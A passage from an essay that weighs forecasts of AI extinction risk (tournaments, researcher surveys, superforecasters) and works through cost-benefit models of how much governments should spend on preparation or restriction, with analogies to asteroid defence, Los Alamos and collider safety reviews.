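Other evidence from the tournament is harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. People who predicted the others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This might mean that the worried participants were out of touch, but it could also reflect who took part. About half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low figures,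 so people who assumed that others shared their opinion would have predicted the group better if they thought the risk was low.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to choose a figure at the high end of the range she considers plausible. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%. Her average score will be best if she reports the mean, about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people think of as a true belief. But a government that calculates expected value also needs the mean, so for that purpose the forecaster has not exaggerated.

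### How much the answer depends on the question

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than the tournament did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

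Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked for the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause such an outcome, so the third probability cannot be higher than the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Respondents also tend to choose round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Even so, the median doubled when the question became narrower, which shows that these figures are not precise measurements.

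Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind, partly because people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. Only 15% of those contacted took part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%.

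The last of these findings is good evidence that the result did not come from a worried minority. It is much weaker evidence that the result is correct, because it shows that people who have barely considered the question also say 5%. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Grace herself doesn't regard the figures as reliable forecasts. She thinks they are useful because they show that people were wrong to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction.

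A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament produced a more troubling result. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it showed them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

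The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so nobody can tell which change lowered the answers. It also doesn't show that the lower figure is closer to what respondents believe, since a list of very unlikely events may pull answers down just as percentages pull them up. A member of the institute's staff thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace adds that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that she knows of no other experiment with such a large effect. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with AI experts. If their 3% also became one in a hundred thousand, the tournament's most quoted figure would mean very little. In its review of the tournament, the institute said it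 was working on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

### Why give a number at all

Molly Hickman, a former employee of the institute who had moved to Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. As Hickman points out, this is itself a claim about the probability of a catastrophe, and readers cannot tell how large an increase they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, but that does not give their own prediction a better foundation than the ones they reject.

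Words for probability also mean different things to different people. Hickman mentions an exercise in which 23 NATO officers translated phrases such as "probably" and "little chance" into percentages and often disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers too. They argue that experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

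Stating probabilities as numbers does let other people check whether they are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off America's power for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, is one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. At least one of the three figures therefore has to change. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had called extinction "extremely unlikely" and the attack "unlikely".

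Hickman also thinks it is useful to watch estimates change. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting, but the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border and had many past invasions to draw on.

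The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, defends probabilities for one-off events more generally. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he observes that the right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin you know is biased in an unknown direction. The number describes the balance between outcomes but not the amount of evidence behind it, which people can ask about separately.

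He then considers a probability from good forecasters, such as Samotsvety's 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events that Samotsvety gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would arrive at something similar, they would update the figure sensibly as news came in, and an oil trader who used it would make better decisions than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks they still have some basis for an estimate. Most technologies do not destroy the world, so the estimate should start low, though higher than for a harmless technology such as a new way of cracking walnuts.

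Narayanan and Kapoor "largely agree" with Alexander about unique events in general. They object only to using AI extinction forecasts in public policy, and they accept that better evidence could in principle change their minds. Alexander's own tests show why someone can agree with him and still distrust these forecasts. Good forecasters do not arrive at similar figures for extinction from AI, nobody can check the figures against how often such things happen, and nobody can show that using them improves decisions. His argument works for Samotsvety's 17%, but it gives much less support to his own 20% estimate that AI will kill everyone by 2100. Giving a number is useful because it makes his belief clear to readers, but it doesn't show that they should share it.

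A policymaker therefore needs to know how well founded a probability is as well as how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's work on this question, think that AI extinction forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about them vary widely. The forecasts therefore lack two of the three things that would justify confidence in them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most when a government multiplies such a forecast by billions of lives, because even a small error in the probability could then justify drastic measures, and in the extreme case the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager.

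### Estimates from 2026

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June. It asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 3% from 2022, because a catastrophe on this scale could leave most people alive.

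The comparison between the two scenarios may be more reliable than either figure. A forecaster who exaggerates every risk tenfold will still be right that fast progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely. If people in 2022 wrongly expected slow progress, the 2026 panel's reasoning suggests that they may also have underestimated the danger.

Superforecasters have changed their minds about the speed of AI progress more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the following spring. Both groups came to expect AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040, but the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much and ended up close to the experts'. If AI comes to outdo nearly all professionals at non-physical work this century, superforecasters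 now expect that to happen by 2047 and experts by 2050. One source of disagreement in 2022 has therefore shrunk. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster figure for the 10% catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the groups also agree more about the danger.

Both groups think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. People will be able to check these forecasts, and a disaster of this size could show whether AI systems fail in the ways the worried forecasters expect.

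A low estimate can also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. Some of the panel's forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected earlier incidents to make governments impose protective rules. If a government decided not to prepare such rules because the estimate was low, it would remove part of the reason the estimate was low. Astronomers avoid this problem by calculating the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. Estimating what would happen if nobody tried to make AI safe is much harder, because companies have to make their systems somewhat controllable to sell them.

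## What 5% and one in a hundred thousand imply for preparation

A worried official might put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5%, a common answer in surveys of AI researchers, while a sceptical one might put it at one in a hundred thousand. These estimates differ by a factor of 5,000. To choose a policy, a government also needs to know what each measure would cost and how much of the danger it would remove.

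If the government counts only people who are alive now, it can compare the two estimates without deciding what the future of humanity is worth. American agencies already do something like this when they write rules on road safety or pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies base this figure on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Agencies ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

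There are about 340 million Americans, so at $10 million each the loss of all of them comes to $3.4 quadrillion, or 3,400 trillion dollars. The expected loss is therefore

0.05 × $3.4 quadrillion = $170 trillion

for the worried official, and

0.00001 × $3.4 quadrillion = $34 billion

for the sceptical one. The larger sum is more than five years of American GDP, and the smaller is about a thousandth of one year's. Each is the most that it would be worth paying to remove the whole danger, which no real measure is likely to do.

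### Two measures and their break-even points

Suppose the government is considering two measures, with figures invented for illustration. Preparation costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. It might consist of testing, incident reporting and emergency planning. Restriction costs $5 trillion, mostly in lost economic growth, and halves the risk. A measure is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost, so the lowest risk at which each one passes is

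preparation: $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.003%, or one in 34,000

restriction: $5 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.29%, or one in 340.

Passing this test does not make restriction the better choice. Compared with preparation, it removes an extra 40% of the risk and costs an extra $4.99 trillion. If the government can choose only one of them, it should prefer restriction only if the risk is above

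$4.99 trillion ÷ (0.4 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.37%.

If it can do both, and restriction halves whatever risk preparation leaves, then restriction is worth adding above about 0.33%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net gain from preparation | Net gain from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (one in a hundred thousand) | $34 billion | −$6.6 billion | −$5 trillion |
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | $330 billion | −$3.3 trillion |
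| 1% | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 5% | $170 trillion | $17 trillion | $80 trillion |

The worried official should support either measure and prefer restriction. The sceptical official should reject both at these prices, but should still pay up to $3.4 billion to remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should want preparation and oppose restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend roughly this combination, although they reject this way of reaching it. The probability therefore determines which measures are worth their cost, as well as whether a government should care about the danger at all. If the median superforecaster's 0.38% from the 2022 tournament applied to people alive now, it would fall almost exactly at the point where restriction becomes preferable to preparation.

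Governments have already spent money on a danger of about one in a hundred thousand. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating impact, removing a 1.2-in-100,000 chance over ten years that an asteroid would wipe out the American population. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $41 billion. Her figure is somewhat too high because it treats an asteroid that could destroy one American city as though it would kill the whole country. Without those smaller asteroids, the benefit is about $24 billion, still eight times the cost. The programme was worth its cost despite the low probability because it was cheap and engineers knew what to do.

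### How much to spend

The two-measure example takes the cost and effect of each measure as given. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend if each extra dollar reduces the risk a little further. In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, sets out, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

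u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming *c* during the period. δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x* on safety, so 1 − δ(x) is the chance of surviving. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it by 1% a year. Spending more on safety lowers u(c) and raises the chance of enjoying V. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good spent on safety as it would on consumption.

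The model also needs a rule for how far money reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Jones sets the risk without any spending, δ₀, at 1% in the baseline. He sets the share of that risk that spending could remove, φ, at one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. A third parameter, α, determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, and Jones chooses it so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. His slides from August 2025 describe this as a reduction from 1% to 0.75%.

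For the value of life, he starts with $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. A typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left when the danger comes, not 40, and the model discounts those years, which brings the figure down to about 122. He also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts more as people have fewer dollars left, and this stops the model from recommending that people spend nearly everything on safety. Together these assumptions give a formula for the best share of income to spend:

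e^(αx) = α × φδ₀ × 122 × (1 − x)²

With α at 6.93 and φδ₀ at 0.005, the two sides are equal when *x* is 0.158. Optimal spending in the model is therefore 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3%. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the baseline figure would fall to 5.9%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

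Under the formula, even the first dollar of spending costs more than it is worth if δ₀ is below roughly 0.24%. With no spending, the left side equals 1 and the right side equals 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × δ₀, or about 423 × δ₀, so the threshold is 1/423. This threshold is calculated from the published formula at its baseline values. The paper does not report it, but does put the best spending at zero for a risk of 0.1%. By the same formula, the worried official should want to spend about a third of GDP and the sceptical official nothing.

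The threshold depends heavily on the assumed returns to spending. In the two-measure example, $10 billion removes a tenth of the risk. On the model's curve, the same reduction would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $9 trillion. That is nearly a thousand times as much, because the curve does not allow for a few cheap measures that work unusually well. A recommendation of zero therefore means that spending is not worthwhile at the assumed rate of return, and it is not a reason to reject a measure that reduces the risk much more cheaply.

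The formula also seems to mix two units of time, expressing spending as a share of ten years' income but valuing life in single years of income. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or some $88,000 a person if a year's income is $56,000, the consumption figure in the paper. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The recommended programme would therefore cost more than twice as much as it was worth. If the formula used ten-year units for both, the 122 would become about 12 and the threshold would rise from 0.24% to 2.4%. The best spending would then be zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk. The simulations use the same formula, so they have the same problem.

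This undermines the most quoted numbers but not the reasoning behind them. Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. His slides end with a smaller sum, $100 billion, which he calls "straightforward to justify". Against a 1% risk, a single payment of $100 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.3%, from 1% to 0.997%. Whether it would do so depends on what the money buys, which we cannot learn from the model.

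### A package of measures

Shulman and Thornley come closer to a real budget. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% in each decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, or at least five ninths of the world's population. This gives an American about a 1% risk of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

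They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They think it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To test whether this is plausible, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that match our own in everything we know but differ in what we are unsure about. The package meets the test if it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

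A reduction of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and the benefits all arrive ten years later, discounted by 7% a year, the highest rate that American regulators use. The benefits are still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

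The case for the package depends on it reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement, not a measurement. That reduction means preventing a catastrophe in one world in a thousand. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen in only about 18 or 19 of those thousand worlds, the package has to prevent about one catastrophe in 18, which is harder than "one in a thousand" suggests. On the cautious assumptions, the package would stop being worthwhile if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Someone who thinks the total risk for the decade is below 0.06% would therefore have to reject it, at least as a defence against events that kill billions.

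The package also covers dangers for which the evidence is very different. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 seem to happen roughly once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley calculate that reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Most of the package can therefore be justified without any estimate of an unprecedented disaster. Someone sceptical of AI risk could support the package for that reason, but their support would not show whether the AI part is justified.

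That part costs at most $10 billion. To be worth that much, on the same cautious assumptions, it would need to reduce the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. The sceptical official should therefore refuse to pay for it even if it were certain to remove all the danger from AI, while the worried official should pay for it if it would remove even one 3,000th of that danger.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that making the long-run future go well is especially important, but they deliberately leave future generations out of their argument. Many people don't accept that it would be an enormous moral loss if future people never existed. A government that acted on that premise would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not keep it in office. Shulman and Thornley instead use a cost-benefit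 test, which is based on what citizens would pay to protect themselves and is already used by American regulators. They expect that a government that funded everything that passed this test would get most of the available reduction in existential risk, because it would already have bought the most effective measures.

### Benefits that a delay would cost

A restriction on AI also delays whatever good AI would do, and if that includes better medicine, people will die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as

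(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom's more detailed models account for safety research and people's reluctance to gamble the years they already have. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, so that researchers can study the finished system. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that counting life-years this way assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. People also care about their children and whether the world continues after them. The paper leaves the interests of future people for later work.

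Jones (2023) reaches more cautious limits with an earlier model. *The A.I. Dilemma* calculates what one-off risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. For people who are fairly averse to risk, the limit is between about 2% and 5%, because extra consumption matters less the more they already have. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to between 25% and 30%. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and a person gains the same thing by avoiding death from cancer as by avoiding death in a catastrophe.

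The two-measure example can include this cost. Suppose restriction delays by one year a set of treatments that would reduce the American death rate from 1% to 0.5%. About 1.7 million more people would die, a loss of $17 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. The total cost of restriction would rise from $5 trillion to $22 trillion. Its break-even risk would rise from 0.29% to about 1.3%, so restriction would still be worth its cost if the risk were 5%.

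However, a government can't count these treatments as certain while treating the danger as remote. As Jones points out, AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same circumstances in which it would improve life most. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology should expect smaller losses from a delay as well as a smaller risk of extinction. The objection also hardly applies to preparation, since testing and emergency planning need not delay anything for long.

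### Measures that fail or backfire

Nobody knows how much a dollar spent on AI safety reduces the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about this, and observed that many people who work on reducing the risk accuse each other of increasing it. Lashkari argues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that governments knew what they would get from closing businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most of the proposals would also affect how quickly AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down.

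The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. This is mainly a prediction about politics, and it could be right even if a slowdown would pass a cost-benefit test. Gans also overlooks cheaper measures, such as independent testing and incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, as does the AI Futures Project.

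When the effectiveness of a measure is uncertain, we can work out how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. If the risk is 5%, a $10 billion measure is worthwhile if it removes at least one part in 17,000 of the danger. If the risk is one in a hundred thousand, it has to remove at least 29%. The worried official can therefore afford to fund many projects that will probably achieve nothing, while the sceptical official needs good evidence that a project works.

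This reasoning fails if a measure could make things worse. Suppose restriction has a 70% chance of halving the risk and a 30% chance of increasing it by half, perhaps because development moves to less careful countries. On average it removes only 20% of the risk, and its break-even point rises from 0.29% to about 0.74%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it removes nothing on average and is not worth taking at any probability. If the bad outcome is more likely, a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case against the measure.

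Chevalier thinks other countries might well respond badly to American efforts to reduce the risk from AI. If the United States pays for AI safety research, other countries benefit without paying and may spend less themselves. If it restricts AI development instead, poorer countries that need the economic benefits more may take greater risks. Bostrom likewise warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. These are reasons to prefer measures that don't depend on other countries' restraint, or to negotiate before restricting anything. Cooperation can also make more measures affordable. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost too much for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

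### Whether the value of a life still applies when everyone dies

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, such as the danger of working on a building site. Chevalier notes that applying this value to extinction means assuming that losing everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. She uses asteroid defence to test whether governments act as if this were true. Dividing the $3 billion by the number of lives it saved on average gives about $750,000 a life, less than a tenth of the official figure.

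This does not show that Americans value their lives less when everyone is in danger. In a 2023 Pew survey that she cites, 60% of adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether spending on such an unlikely danger is high enough. That judgment would be even harder with AI, because nobody can measure the probability. But even if $750,000 were the right value, the worried official would reach the same conclusion, because the break-even points would rise to about 0.04% for preparation and 3.9% for restriction, both below 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would now reject restriction.

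Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, and that this would justify more caution.

Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would have to pay $500,000 to avoid a 5% chance at the same rate. Most people don't have $500,000, so Americans could not actually pay the $170 trillion. The cost of each measure per person is a more useful figure. Restriction would cost about $14,700 per person and, at a risk of 5%, would reduce each person's chance of dying by 2.5 percentage points. Preparation would cost about $29 per person. At a risk of one in a hundred thousand, it would reduce each person's chance of dying by one in a million, and people who behave as the official figure implies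 would pay only $10 for that.

### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones considers a modest case in which people care about one future generation as large as the present one. Because its members would have their whole lives ahead of them, he values each of their lives twice as much as the remaining life of an average American today. This triples what is at stake and raises the model's recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, though the problem with units affects both figures.

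In the two-measure example, tripling the stake divides the break-even probabilities by three, to about 0.001% for preparation and 0.1% for restriction. Preparation would then just pass at one in a hundred thousand, with a benefit of $10.2 billion for a cost of $10 billion. If people count many more generations, both measures pass at much lower probabilities. If the future has no limit, almost any cost can seem justified, however small the probability.

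Counting future generations adds more weight to catastrophes that would prevent those generations from living than to a disaster that killed most people but left enough survivors to rebuild. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at only 0.1%. A government that cared mainly about the distant future would therefore move money from nuclear risk towards the risks from AI and engineered pandemics.

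Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk with AI. Jones examines an extreme case in which AI makes consumption unlimited. If AI does not improve health, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk that fairly cautious people should accept from about 7% to 3%, since there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

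Shulman and Thornley suggest that cost-benefit analysis include future people, without letting them dominate the calculation, by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. American regulators have sometimes done this. The Justice Department, for example, has considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These refuges would probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because they would save few of the people alive today.

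## How errors in the estimate change the answer

The break-even calculations treat the sceptical official's one in a hundred thousand and the worried official's 5% as exact. Either estimate could rest on a mistake, and a mistake matters far more for a very small probability than for a moderate one.

### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Suppose a report on some danger concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that readers should not simply adopt this figure, because it is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. They also have to allow for model error, the possibility that the argument itself is wrong. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

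P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Say the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in a hundred thousand. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same doubts would barely change a moderate estimate, lowering 10% to 9.99%.

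Serious mistakes in research are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Checking the calculations could have caught the error that lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. But it would not have corrected Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

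Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could be flawed. In their example, they raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were only a 10% chance that they were right to raise it, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

The sceptical official presumably has some reassuring argument about AI, for example that organisations will never give much power to an unreliable system. Suppose the risk would be 5% if that argument were wrong, and zero otherwise. The official can keep to one in a hundred thousand only if

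0.05 × P(not A) ≤ 0.00001,

which means that the argument can be wrong at most once in 5,000 times. Few arguments about how companies will behave over several decades are that reliable, and Kapoor and Narayanan have already admitted to overconfidence about the precautions companies would take. If the argument had one chance in a hundred of being wrong, the total risk would be 0.05%, which is enough to justify preparation in the earlier example but not restriction.

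The 5% is the weak point in this reasoning. If the reassuring argument fails, the official should return to what she would have believed without it, which need not match what worried people believe. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1% can still put it at one in 100,000 after hearing the argument, even if the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

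Doubt lowers high estimates too, but more slowly. If the worried official thinks there is a 10% chance that the case for 5% is worthless and the risk is zero, the estimate falls only to 4.5%. To lower it to one in a hundred thousand, the official would have to be 99.98% sure that the case was worthless.

NASA once relied on the same figure as the sceptical official, one in 100,000. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, managers told investigators that they had aimed for that risk of catastrophic failure, as the philosopher Huw Price recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'.

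Price concludes that people who want to set aside a catastrophic risk carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want it taken seriously. As a rule about what deserves attention, this follows from the size of the possible loss. But people who advocate restrictions must still justify them, because restrictions have downsides even when the danger deserves attention.

### Igniting the atmosphere

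During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might destroy the world by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe estimated that the first bomb would not produce a high enough temperature or pressure for this to happen. But Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* reports that the scientists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere, because nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would react. They still tested the bomb in July 1945.

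A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller made the argument in a classified report for Los Alamos. They compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed at temperatures that only much larger bombs could reach. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

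The report gives no probability of disaster. But Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer, in an interview published in 1959, that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a number. He asked Bethe, who thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

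Bethe may well have been right, but in 1954 designers from the same laboratory badly underestimated another bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Their model had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the theory and knew the stakes, so expertise and care do not make the chance of a flaw negligible. The argument about the atmosphere was stronger mainly because Konopinski and his co-authors had left room for mistakes by assuming the worst at each step.

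### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create a black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, examined these fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and concluded that established physics firmly excluded all three. A dangerous strangelet, for example, would have to form in the collider, last long enough at a tiny size, carry a negative charge and belong to a kind of matter that is stable in bulk, and experts thought each of these unlikely. The reviewers also noted that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions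 of years without destroying it.

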